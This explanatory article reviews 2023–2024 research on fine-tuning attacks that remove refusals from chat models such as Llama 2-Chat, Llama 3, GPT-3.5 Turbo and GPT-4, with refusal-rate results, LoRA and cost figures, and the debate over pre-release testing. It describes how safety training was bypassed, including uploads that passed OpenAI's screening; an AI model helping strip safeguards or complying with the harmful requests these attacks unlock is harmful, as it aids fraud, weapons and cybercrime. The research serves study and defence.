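# Fine-tuning attacks on safety training in 2023 and the case against testing models only as shipped

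## Safety training, fine-tuning and the 2023 plans to test models before release

A fine-tuning attack is a short run of extra training that removes a language model's refusals. Companies that sell or publish chat models train them to refuse harmful requests, such as for help with fraud or weapons, and check before release that they do. In autumn 2023, several research groups showed that anyone able to retrain such a model could undo this training quickly and cheaply. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) undid it in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents.

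The finding mattered for policy because several prominent 2023 proposals for governing advanced AI relied on testing models before release. Critics concluded that as-shipped evaluation, which tests a model only in the form its developer releases, reveals little if other people can change the model afterwards. Judging that conclusion requires some knowledge of how a chat model is trained to refuse requests.

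### How a chat model learns to refuse

A large language model predicts text, which it reads and writes as tokens (words or pieces of words). Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers turn such a model into a chat model in stages. Meta documented these stages in detail for Llama 2-Chat, which it published in July 2023. Llama 2-Chat became one of the main targets of the attacks that autumn.

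In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, used 2 trillion tokens of publicly available data. Training four sizes of model, from 7 billion to 70 billion weights, took 3.3 million GPU hours, of which the smallest took 184,320. A classifier rated about 0.2 per cent of sampled documents as probably toxic. Meta chose not to filter such material aggressively, partly so that the model could be used for tasks like detecting hate speech, and partly because models pretrained on less filtered text had needed fewer examples in safety training. A pretrained model continues whatever text it is given and does not reliably follow or decline instructions. Touvron and colleagues warn against deploying the pretrained Llama 2 without further safety work.

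Instruction tuning trains the text predictor to answer prompts. People write example prompts with good answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce those answers. Meta started with public collections of such examples but found many of them poor. It got better results from a smaller set written by its own contractors, and stopped collecting at 27,540 examples.

Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, begins with the same method but different examples. Meta's annotators wrote prompts that they thought might draw out an unsafe answer, on subjects from theft to medical advice, and then wrote the safe answer that the model should give. The model's safe answers were soon more detailed, in many cases, than the average annotator's, so after a few thousand demonstrations Meta switched entirely to human feedback.

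In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators choose between two answers instead of writing one. Meta collected over 1.4 million of these choices, some about helpfulness and some about safety, and used them to train reward models, separate networks that give any answer a score. Suppose that *x* is the prompt, *y_c* the answer that the annotator chose, *y_r* the rejected one and *r* the score. The basic training loss is then

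$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the score of the chosen answer climbs above the score of the other. Meta built one reward model for helpfulness and one for safety because the two aims can conflict: instructions for making a bomb help the person who asked for them and are unsafe all the same. The chat model then produced answers, the reward models scored them, and further training made the high-scoring answers likelier. Meta went through five versions in this way. When the researchers asked for a scam email, an early version wrote one; the latest version refused.

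Meta added a step it calls context distillation. The team put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before hostile prompts, then trained the model on its own safer answers without the instruction. This made some answers vague and preachy, so the team kept a distilled answer only where the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

To test how much safety data a model needs, Touvron and colleagues held about 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed and raised the number of safety samples in steps from none to about 100,000. The worst answers gradually disappeared while the average helpfulness score stayed level. However, the added safety data also increased false refusals, where the model turns down a harmless request. The false refusal rate was roughly 0.05 per cent on ordinary prompts, but much higher on 210 prompts that the team had designed to look dangerous,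 such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack.

More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud, also attacked the model by hand, an exercise known as red teaming. Over several rounds on the 7-billion-weight model, the number of prompts that produced a forbidden answer fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour. Some testers looked at whether the models could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Touvron and colleagues report in one sentence that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated". Meta held back the 34-billion-weight version because it had not had time to red-team it sufficiently.

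### The fine-tuning objective, and who can use it

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. Instruction tuning is itself a form of it, and so is the part of safety training that uses demonstrations. The procedure does not become unavailable once the developer has finished. Qi and colleagues write it as follows:

$$\underset{\Delta\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\big(a_i \mid [s_i, u_i];\ \theta + \Delta\theta\big)$$

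Here *m* is the number of training examples, indexed by *i*. Each example has a system prompt *s_i* (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation), a user's message *u_i* and a target answer *a_i*. θ is the model's weights as its developer left them, including the effects of safety training, and Δθ is the change that fine-tuning makes to them. *p*(…) is the probability that the model with the changed weights would output exactly *a_i* given *s_i* and *u_i*. "Argmin" denotes the Δθ that makes the sum as small as possible.

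The negative logarithm penalizes low probabilities for the target answer. The penalty is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as it approaches 0. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 at a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 at 0.01. Reducing the total penalty is therefore the same as raising the total log-probability of the target answers. A model writes one token at a time, so the log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. In practice, training starts with Δθ at zero and takes many small steps, each making the next token of some target answer a little more probable, rather than solving for the best Δθ directly.

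The formula has no term specific to refusals. Training makes the target answers more likely, whether they are refusals, as when Meta used it, or compliance with harmful requests. If the examples have nothing to do with safety, no term in the sum preserves the existing refusals. The formula doesn't determine how far a change learned from *m* examples spreads to requests outside the set, which the experiments of 2023 set out to measure.

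People outside the developing company can fine-tune a model in two ways. The first is to download released weights, which are model parameters that the developer publishes so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and retrain the model. Meta released Llama 2 this way in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, in both chat and plain pretrained versions. Its licence and acceptable-use policy forbid unlawful uses, and Qi and colleagues point out that its user guide explicitly recommends fine-tuning for custom products. Once someone has downloaded the weights, Meta doesn't see the data used to fine-tune them or the resulting model.

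In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples and the company retrains the model on its own machines. The customer can use the new model over the internet but doesn't receive the weights. OpenAI began offering this for GPT-3.5 Turbo on 22 August 2023, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI now lets users fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo for specific tasks* (2023) reported that day, and promised it for GPT-4 in the autumn. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, lists modest uses, such as a bot that always replies in German, output in a fixed format, and a tone that suits a brand. Training on a 100,000-token file for three passes would cost $2.40.

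OpenAI also said that, to preserve the default model's safety features, it checked customers' training data for unsafe examples with its existing content filter and a second filter based on GPT-4. It fixed almost all of the training procedure (Qi and colleagues could set only the number of passes through the data), and because it continued to run the finished model, it could in principle test or withdraw it. None of these controls exists for a downloaded copy of Llama 2. A successful attack on a hosted model is therefore evidence about the provider's safeguards as well as about the model.

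### Counting refusals

Results on both routes depend on the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. A person or program has to decide which answers count as refusals.

The easiest way to count refusals is phrase matching, in which a script searches each answer for stock wording such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts a refusal wherever it finds some. Anyone can repeat the count and get the same number. But the script misses refusals in unfamiliar words and treats nonsense as compliance. It also miscounts answers that open with a refusal and then comply. Meta's red teamers found that some versions of Llama 2-Chat did this, calling a request inappropriate and then continuing with "With that said" and the forbidden content. Fine-tuning may change a model's phrasing as well as its behavior, so evaluators need to read the answers when the number of matched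 phrases falls.

Human raters can judge a whole answer, not just its opening words. For its main safety test of Llama 2-Chat, Meta wrote 1,351 single prompts and 623 longer conversations designed to provoke safety violations. Three raters scored each answer from 5 (no violation and very helpful) down to 1 (severe violation), and an answer counted as a violation if a majority gave it a 1 or 2. Agreement among the raters was high, at 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Llama 2-Chat did as well as or better than the models Meta compared it with, including ChatGPT. Longer conversations generally produced more violations than single prompts.

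A low violation percentage can mean little by itself. In that test, Falcon, an open model from another developer, and the 34-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat had similar violation percentages, 3.88 and 4.45. Falcon's was low largely because its answers were short, often a sentence or two, which left less room for violations but also made them less useful. A low violation percentage also doesn't imply a high refusal rate, since a careful and helpful reply to a loaded question is neither a violation nor a refusal. Touvron and colleagues caution that the prompts had limited coverage, the guidelines left room for personal judgement, and the content standards probably favoured Meta's model. Raters are also slow and expensive, and without special knowledge they can tell that an answer looks like a dangerous procedure but not whether the procedure would work.

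Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 as the rater. They wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. For each answer, they gave GPT-4 the policy, the instruction, the answer and a scoring guide, and it returned a score from 1 to 5. On this scale 5 is the most harmful, the reverse of Meta's. They call the share of answers that score 5 the harmfulness rate. They also report the average score, which is useful because answers that score 4 don't count toward the rate. They also compared GPT-4's judgments with those of human raters.

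A GPT-4 judge can grade hundreds of answers quickly and is less likely than a phrase list to misclassify an answer because it contains an apology. But it is still a model applying a written policy, so it can misread an answer, and it may give a 5 to instructions that are confident but useless. A high harmfulness rate therefore shows that the tested model has stopped refusing, but not how much damage its answers could do. Qi and colleagues also switched off the randomness in the models' replies to make their measurements steadier. This is good practice for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, but a user who asks the same question several times at ordinary settings may get an answer that did not appear in the test.

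### What the 2023 proposals wanted tests to decide

All of these counts belong to safeguard evaluation, which tests whether a model's refusals and filters hold. The policy proposals of 2023 paired it with dangerous-capability evaluation, which measures what harmful tasks a model can do, whether or not it would refuse them.

In May, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), a group from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, set out the general scheme in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. They wanted developers to determine whether a model has capabilities such as breaking into computer systems or helping to build weapons, and separately whether it is disposed to use them harmfully. Refusals belong to the second question, since their list of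 behaviours to check includes whether the model resists malicious users who try to reach its dangerous capabilities. Under their rule of thumb, a model counts as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it, and its developer would then need very strong controls before deploying it.

The results would inform a risk assessment used to decide whether to deploy the model and with what guardrails. Shevlane and colleagues compared this with safety testing for food, drugs, airliners and cars. They proposed that a developer begin with a small deployment and widen it as evidence of safety built up, rather than rely on a single test just before launch. Outside researchers and independent auditors would contribute their own tests.

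In July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) considered putting the idea into law in *Frontier AI Regulation*. One option was to require a government licence to deploy the most capable models widely. A developer would get and keep the licence by showing that it met a set of safety standards. The standards included assessments of a model's dangerous capabilities and of its "controllability", which covers how far it refuses harmful requests and how well the refusals withstand deliberate attack. Depending on the results, the developer might release the model without restriction, release it with safeguards, or not release it at all. Their example of a safeguard was more safety training to make the model avoid risky instructions.

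They attached conditions to the licensing idea that later summaries often omit. They thought a licence was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, and that requiring one for the models of 2023 could have burdened developers out of proportion to the risk. They would count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raised the risk of harm compared with what people could already do without it. Both groups of researchers also expected models to change after release, and wanted assessments to continue.

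Governments and legislators also acted that season, but gave less detail about the tests. On 21 July Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, according to a notice from the American National Standards Institute, *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). Eight more companies had joined by 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The July pledge, published by the White House as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commits the companies to internal and external red teaming for all major public releases within its scope, with attention to weapons, cyber attacks and a model's ability to copy itself. The companies also agreed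 to publish the safety evaluations they carried out. The commitments would last until regulation on the same issues came into force.

The pledge's promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, and the text names GPT-4 as part of that existing frontier. This excluded Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, Touvron and colleagues list GPT-4 at 86.4, GPT-3.5 at 70.0 and the largest Llama 2 at 68.9. The attacks that autumn were therefore mostly on models the pledge did not cover, and they are relevant to it because of what they suggest about the stronger models to come.

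Inside Privacy reported in *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) that the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced an outline for an AI law on 8 September. The one-page text from Blumenthal's office would require companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, a company would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and the oversight body could audit it. The two senators later introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced systems to submit them for testing before deployment, according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*.

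These four documents often appear together as proposals for testing before release, but they attach different consequences to a test. The White House pledge committed a company to test and to publish, but set no result that would keep a model off the market. The senators' outline required a testing programme for a licence, but did not specify what the tests must show. Only the two research papers made release depend on the findings, and by their reasoning a capable model could qualify in two ways. Testers might find no dangerous capability, in which case the model's refusals would matter much less for harm on the scale these researchers had in mind. Or they might find one and judge the safeguards strong enough to contain it, so the decision to release would depend partly on the refusals. The evidence for those refusals would come from tests on the original weights θ, but anyone who fine-tuned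 the model afterwards would be using different weights, θ + Δθ.

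## Removing refusals from Llama 2 and other models with released weights

In October 2023 three groups of researchers retrained chat models whose weights anyone could download, and counted how many refusals were left. *Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attacked eight models from five organisations. Qi and colleagues attacked the smallest Llama 2-Chat as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo. A group centred on Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI systems, attacked the larger versions of Llama 2-Chat in two papers. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) covered the version with 13 billion weights, and *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) concentrated on the version with 70 billion. The two Palisade papers share three authors and a test set, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

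### Small sets of harmful examples

To find out how cheaply an attacker could assemble the training data, Yang and colleagues had language models write almost all of it. One model wrote questions in categories that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, and another answered them. The team then selected a varied subset and checked 100 question-and-answer pairs by hand. The prohibited categories included legal opinions and investment advice as well as fraud and physical harm. The researchers excluded illegal activity, hate speech and malware from the training data and drew their 200 test questions from those three categories, so a model that complied had carried over what it learned from other subjects.

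Before the attack, the two Llama 2-Chat models in the experiment, with 7 and 13 billion weights, gave forbidden answers to none of the test questions. Falcon-7B-Instruct, from the Technology Innovation Institute, gave the most of the eight models, at 25.5 per cent. The team then trained each model on the 100 pairs, which took no more than one GPU hour (one graphics processor working for an hour). Afterwards, all eight models complied with between 98 and 99.5 per cent of the questions. Llama 2-Chat 7B finished at 98.5 per cent and Falcon at 99, so how well a model had refused at the start made almost no difference.

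The team filtered out obvious refusals with phrase-matching rules, read the remaining answers, and averaged the results of three repetitions.

Yang and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning examples they used on the 13-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat. Fifty examples produced a violation rate of 93 per cent, 100 produced 99.5 per cent, and both 500 and 2,000 produced 100 per cent. By their count, Meta had used about 100,000 examples to make this model safe. Two annotators graded the attacked model's answers for severity and put 76 per cent in the top grade, "extreme harm", and 18 per cent in the grade below. They judged how harmful the answers looked and did not try out any instructions.

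The training data consisted of single questions in English, but the effect extended to longer conversations and other languages. When annotators continued 30 conversations that had begun with an unsafe answer, 28 still had unsafe answers in the second turn. When the team translated the test questions, the attacked Llama 2-Chat complied with 98.5 per cent of them in Chinese and 92.5 per cent in French. Before the retraining, the model had refused every question in English but complied with about 19 per cent in each of the other two languages.

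Qi and colleagues used even fewer examples, taken from a collection of hostile conversations published by Anthropic, and made sure none overlapped with their 330 test instructions. Llama-2-7b-Chat started with a harmfulness rate of 0.3 per cent, or one answer out of 330. Ten examples raised the rate to 50 per cent with only five updates to the weights. Fifty examples raised it to 80.3 per cent and 100 to 80.0 per cent, a difference of one answer. The average score on the five-point scale rose from 1.06 to 3.58 with ten examples and to 4.54 with 100.

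After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the same model complied 98.5 per cent of the time in Yang and colleagues' tests but had a harmfulness rate of 80 per cent in Qi and colleagues' tests. Much of this gap probably comes from the scoring, since Yang's team counted every answer that complied, while Qi's harmfulness rate counts only the most harmful answers. Yang's annotators gave their top grade to 76 per cent of answers, which is close to Qi's figure, but they were grading a larger model, and the two teams used different questions and training data.

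### BadLlama and the 70-billion-weight model

The Palisade group used much more data. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024), a later paper from the same organisation, reports about 18,000 low-quality question-and-answer pairs for BadLlama and about 5,000 better ones for the 70-billion-weight model. The group left the training examples and exact methods out of both earlier papers to avoid helping imitators, so outsiders cannot repeat either experiment exactly. But Yang and colleagues described their set-up, and Qi and colleagues published code, so other researchers can check the basic finding without Palisade's data.

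*unRLHF* (Gade, Ladish and Lermen, 2023), a post of 12 October, first described the BadLlama work. Gade and colleagues published the paper on 31 October and revised it twice in 2024. They tested the model on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions. The original Llama 2-Chat refused 99.03 per cent of them, and BadLlama refused 2.11 per cent. With three attempts at each instruction, BadLlama's refusals fell to zero, while the original model still refused 98.65 per cent.

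Gade and colleagues counted refusals on AdvBench by matching stock phrases. They considered AdvBench weak because 24 of its 520 instructions were slight variations on a single request about bombs, and it had little on biological weapons or other large-scale harms. So they created their own test, RefusalBench, with 783 prompts in seven categories, including weapons, hacking and harassment. GPT-4 generated most of the prompts from the researchers' examples.

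Three contractors judged the answers to RefusalBench without knowing which model had written them, and disagreed in 3 per cent of cases. They found that Llama 2-Chat almost always refused, while BadLlama followed about 99.5 per cent of the instructions in most categories and 90 per cent for hate speech. Another evaluator rated the usefulness of each answer, and BadLlama's averaged between "moderately" and "very" helpful. One person's ratings on a three-point scale are weak evidence of usefulness, but they suggest that the model was answering the questions and not producing nonsense.

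Lermen and colleagues applied a cheaper training method to all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat. The retrained version of the largest model refused 5 of the 520 instructions in AdvBench. On RefusalBench, the original model refused 618 of 783 prompts (78.9 per cent), and the retrained model refused 3 (0.4 per cent). An annotator who read all of the retrained model's answers counted 4 refusals.

The starting refusal rate of 78.9 per cent looks too low, because the BadLlama contractors found that the 13-billion-weight model refused nearly everything on a test of the same name and size. Lermen and colleagues searched for only eleven phrases, so they may well have missed refusals worded differently. They had a person check the retrained model's answers but not the original's. The real fall in refusals was probably larger than they reported.

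They also tried a simple change to the wording of the prompts. This alone lowered the original models' refusal rate on AdvBench to between 30 and 50 per cent, and the retrained models' rate to zero. Meta's safeguards could therefore fail even for someone without access to the weights. Fine-tuning made them fail almost completely, and users didn't have to search for a prompt that worked. In a small trial with two models, Lermen and colleagues found that five automatically generated attack prompts often failed or distorted the answer, for instance by making the model mention things that appeared only in the attack text.

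### Low-rank adaptation

Yang's and Qi's teams adjusted every weight in the models they attacked. Yang's team had a machine with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs but left the largest Llama 2-Chat model for future work because of hardware limits. Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned that model on a single GPU using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a general method from 2021 that companies and hobbyists also use for ordinary customisation.

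Memory is the main obstacle to retraining a large model. Ordinary fine-tuning has to store each weight, the current correction to it, and usually a running record of earlier corrections. Volkov cites a figure of more than 780 gigabytes for a Llama model with 65 billion weights.

LoRA avoids most of this by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small addition to them. Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. Each matrix *W* converts a list of numbers *x* passing through the network into another list *h*. In an ordinary model *h* = *Wx*. With LoRA, the formula becomes

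$$h = Wx + BAx$$

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. Their product *BA* has the same shape as *W*, so it can serve as the change to *W*, one part of the Δθ in the fine-tuning objective. *r*, called the rank, is much smaller than *d* or *k*. Training adjusts only *A* and *B*, which together contain *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers, compared with *dk* in *W*. For example, if *d* and *k* are both 4,000 and *r* is 10, training adjusts 80,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

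The saving comes with a restriction, because every change must have the form *BA* and so can only shift the matrix's output along *r* directions, however much data the user supplies. LoRA would do badly on a task that required a more complicated change, but removing refusals evidently did not require one.

Since the original weights stay fixed, the user can also store them less precisely, a step called quantization. At 8 bits (one byte) per weight, 70 billion weights occupy about 70 gigabytes. Lermen and colleagues put the total memory for training at 70 to 80 gigabytes, which a single large GPU of 2023 could provide. At 4 bits per weight, they estimated a minimum of 35 gigabytes.

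Full fine-tuning had already worked on the smaller models, so the attack did not depend on LoRA. LoRA let people who could rent a single processor carry out the same attack, and extended it to what Lermen and colleagues describe as the most capable model with released weights when it was published.

### Costs, results and general ability compared

An attack that also damaged the model's abilities would be much less concerning, so all three groups' results should be read alongside some measure of what the model could still do. The table gives the main figures. The teams scored answers differently, so a higher number in one row does not necessarily mean a more successful attack.

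| Study | Model | Training examples | Cost | Before and after, on harmful requests | Before and after, on general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Eight chat models, 7 to 13 billion weights | 100 | Up to 1 GPU hour | Complied with 0–25.5%, then 98–99.5% | Average of six tests changed by between −1.0 and +2.6 points |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat, 7 billion | 10 or 100 | 5 weight updates (10 examples) | Harmfulness rate 0.3%, then 50% (10 examples) or 80% (100) | – |
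| Gade and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat, 13 billion | About 18,000 | Under $200 | Refused 99.03%, then 2.11% (AdvBench) | Slightly lower on most of eight tests |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat, 70 billion | About 5,000 | Under $200, one GPU | Refused 78.9%, then 0.4% (RefusalBench) | MMLU 62%, then 63% |

Average ability scores barely changed, but scores on individual tests changed more. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the 13-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat dropped from 43.1 to 40.6 on school mathematics. Baichuan 2-7B, from the Chinese company Baichuan, lost 6 points on a test of physical common sense and gained 8 on one of general reasoning. Yang and colleagues suggest that safety training may have held some abilities back and that the attack restored them. Since some scores rose and others fell, ordinary variation between training runs could also explain the pattern. The one-point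 gains that Lermen and colleagues found on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, are too small to count as improvements. The tests do support the weaker claim that the attacked models kept roughly the knowledge they had.

Gade and colleagues compared their bill with the cost of creating the model in the first place. Pretraining the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 took 368,640 GPU hours. They priced each hour at $1.50, which gives

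$$368{,}640 \times \$1.50 = \$552{,}960, \qquad \frac{\$552{,}960}{\$200} \approx 2{,}765$$

BadLlama cost less than $200 at the same hourly rate, so pretraining was more than 2,700 times as expensive as removing the refusals. At that rate, $200 buys about 133 GPU hours. Yang and colleagues used at most one GPU hour for a model of the same size, so by their figures the ratio is at least 368,640 to 1. Gade and colleagues estimated that pretraining the whole Llama 2 family cost $4,967,424.

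These sums cover rented computing time and leave out wages, data and expertise on both sides. The comparison is also with pretraining, which the attack does not undo. Gade and colleagues had hypothesised that fine-tuning would be at least as effective at removing safeguards as at adding them, but they did not estimate the cost of Meta's safety training, which they would have needed to test the hypothesis on cost. The ratio indicates how much a person who wants a capable model without refusals saves by starting from weights that Meta has already paid to train.

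Gade and colleagues write that BadLlama cost under $200 even without techniques like LoRA, but Volkov later listed it as a LoRA run on a quantized model. If Volkov is right, full fine-tuning might have cost more, though Yang's result suggests it probably didn't have to.

### "Uncensored" models and their makers' reasons

When these papers appeared, anyone could already download a Llama model that refused few requests. Hobbyists had been publishing models they called uncensored on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Gade and colleagues list such versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Vicuna, a chat model from the Large Model Systems Organization.

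The developer Eric Hartford, who made some of these models, explained his reasons in the blog post *Uncensored Models*, which Plushcap's *Run Llama 2 uncensored locally* dates to May 2023. He accepts that a chatbot open to the general public should resist dangerous questions. His complaint is about models that people run themselves, many of which were trained on answers written by ChatGPT and so picked up its refusals and what he considers an American and politically liberal outlook. He thinks people of different countries, parties and religions should be able to have a model that suits them.

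He also argues that refusals get in the way of legitimate work. A novelist may need a villain who does terrible things, and a person may be curious about how a bomb works without any intention of building one. Meta found that more safety data led to more refusals of harmless requests, which gives this complaint some support. Another reason is ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." His last reason, a technical one, is that anyone who wants to add their own values to a model needs to start from a version that does not already have someone else's.

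Hartford's reasons concern users with lawful aims, and for other users he relies on personal responsibility. A note on the Hugging Face page for *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored* warns that the model "has no guardrails" and compares it to a knife, a gun, a lighter or a car, whose user is responsible for what happens. Holding users responsible assigns blame after an injury but doesn't make the injury less likely, as Meta's refusals were meant to do.

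Most uncensored Llama 2 models were made without attacking safety training. Lermen and colleagues explain that the makers usually started with the pretrained model, which Meta had released alongside the chat models, and taught it to follow instructions using data that contained no refusals. Even if Meta had made Llama 2-Chat's refusals impossible to remove, people could still have trained the pretrained model this way.

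Gade and colleagues found a hobbyist model somewhat less compliant than their own BadLlama. The model, WizardLM-1.0-uncensored, was based on the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 and led Hugging Face's rankings of uncensored models of that type. It refused 13.26 per cent of the AdvBench instructions, compared with BadLlama's 2.11 per cent, and followed between 60 and 80 per cent of those in each RefusalBench category. Human evaluators also found it less helpful than BadLlama overall, but better on hate speech.

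Lermen and colleagues cited the existence of such models as one reason to think a leak of their own would do little extra harm. They still kept their model private, and noted that a developer cannot recall weights once they are public. The same applies to the hobbyists' releases. Hugging Face still offered WizardLM-13B-Uncensored for download in August 2026.

### Badllama 3 and the falling cost of the attack

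In July 2024 Volkov repeated the experiment on Llama 3, Meta's next generation of models. Using LoRA and a quantized model, he removed the refusals from the version with 8 billion weights in five minutes on one GPU, for under 50 cents. The 70-billion-weight version took 45 minutes and cost under $2.50. Nine months earlier, the Llama 2 model of the same size had cost up to $200. Newer methods reduced the times to about one minute for the smaller Llama 3 model and 30 minutes for the larger one.

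Volkov measured the results on HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts with a classifier that detects whether a model attempted the task. The smaller model's compliance rose from 3.6 to 96.4 per cent on prompts about chemical and biological weapons or drugs, and from 3.1 to 95.4 per cent on prompts about illegal activities. The larger model was less strict before the attack. It complied with 39 per cent of the prompts about cybercrime before the attack and all of them afterwards.

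Requests for copyrighted text were the exception. The attacked 8-billion-weight model's score on them fell from 27 to 17 per cent, and the larger model's stayed at about 32 per cent. HarmBench counts a success in this category only if the model reproduces the text correctly, which requires having memorised it. In the other categories, a failed attempt at the task counts as much as a successful one, and Volkov cautions that a model could score highly while producing gibberish.

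Volkov describes the loss of general ability as minimal, which is fair for most tests. On an abbreviated version of MMLU, the smaller model went from 58.0 to 57.5 per cent and the larger from 72.3 to 74.3. Scores in school mathematics fell more, from 76.0 to 67.6 per cent in the smaller model and from 91.6 to 87.0 in the larger. Some of this may be noise, because he used shortened tests that only approximate the full scores, but both models did worse at mathematics.

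According to Volkov, the computing time needed to remove safety training fell from hundreds of GPU hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024, but this trend is less certain than the figures suggest. He cites no attack from 2022 and instead extrapolates from Alpaca, a 2023 project that fine-tuned a Llama model with 7 billion weights in 24 GPU hours. His figure for 2023 comes from private communication about BadLlama, although Yang and colleagues needed at most one GPU hour that autumn. He also compares models of similar ability rather than similar size, so part of the reduction comes from improvements in small models. The price did fall between BadLlama and Badllama 3, but much of that drop occurred because the first experiment used more data and computing time than it needed.

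Volkov expected a further two- to tenfold reduction to be possible in 2025, but at $2.50 a run, this would hardly change who could afford the attack. Most users would not have to carry it out themselves, because LoRA's additions to the weights fit into a file of less than 100 megabytes, which one person can produce and others can attach to their own copies of the model. Someone published a high-quality version of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 without the refusals 20 days after Meta released the model.

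## Removing refusals through OpenAI's fine-tuning service

To remove refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4, a customer had to send training data to OpenAI, which then trained the model. Three groups of researchers did this in the last three months of 2023, and their papers also record which attempts OpenAI's checks stopped.

### What the customer and the company control

In 2023, customers controlled only the training examples and the number of passes through them, though OpenAI later let them configure other training settings. OpenAI could screen the examples, add its own, test or withdraw the finished model, and monitor the requests that customers sent to it.

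An attacker using OpenAI's fine-tuning service has less freedom than one with released weights, who can try any training method and keep the resulting model permanently. But an attacker using the service needs only an account and a file of examples, not a graphics processor or training code.

### Ten harmful examples and GPT-3.5 Turbo

Qi and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo with examples from the same Anthropic collection that they used on Llama 2, and tested it on the same 330 harmful instructions. They used the same system prompt before and after training, so the prompt could not account for any change in the model's answers.

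The original model had a harmfulness rate of 1.8 per cent, meaning that 6 of its 330 answers received the worst score. Training on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, raised the rate to 88.8 per cent and the average score from 1.13 to 4.75 out of 5. Larger training sets made little difference, with rates of 87.0 per cent for 50 examples and 91.8 per cent for 100.

Fine-tuning on ten examples had a greater effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on the smallest Llama 2-Chat, whose harmfulness rate reached 50 per cent. This doesn't establish that OpenAI's safety training was weaker than Meta's, because the researchers chose the fine-tuning settings for Llama 2 while OpenAI chose them for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and different settings could have changed either result.

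The retrained models still wrote coherent answers and handled ordinary tasks, and did slightly better than the originals on a few of those tasks. Qi and colleagues published the same figures at ICLR 2024, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference.

To run the experiment, the team had to upload openly harmful examples to OpenAI and then send hundreds of harmful questions to the fine-tuned models. As far as they could tell, none of this set off OpenAI's screening of training data or any other safety measure it had built for fine-tuning.

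### 340 examples and GPT-4

GPT-4 was the most capable model available at the time, and OpenAI had put more work into its refusals, so it might have resisted fine-tuning attacks better. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, as part of a red-teaming project with OpenAI before the company made GPT-4 fine-tuning generally available.

Three undergraduate assistants read OpenAI's usage policy and wrote 78 prompts that violated it, which took about an hour. The team added the 520 instructions in AdvBench and randomly set aside 59 prompts for testing. They used an uncensored version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to answer the remaining 539, so publicly released weights helped them attack an OpenAI model whose weights were private. One of the researchers then removed the answers that weren't harmful, leaving a training set of 340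 prompts with answers.

GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 4 of the 59 test prompts (6.8 per cent) before fine-tuning and to 56 (94.9 per cent) afterwards. The four it answered before fine-tuning asked for tax advice, an article promoting gambling, and emails advertising payday loans and a multi-level marketing scheme. Zhan and colleagues thought it was unclear whether three of these broke the rules, so the original GPT-4 had refused nearly every plainly forbidden request.

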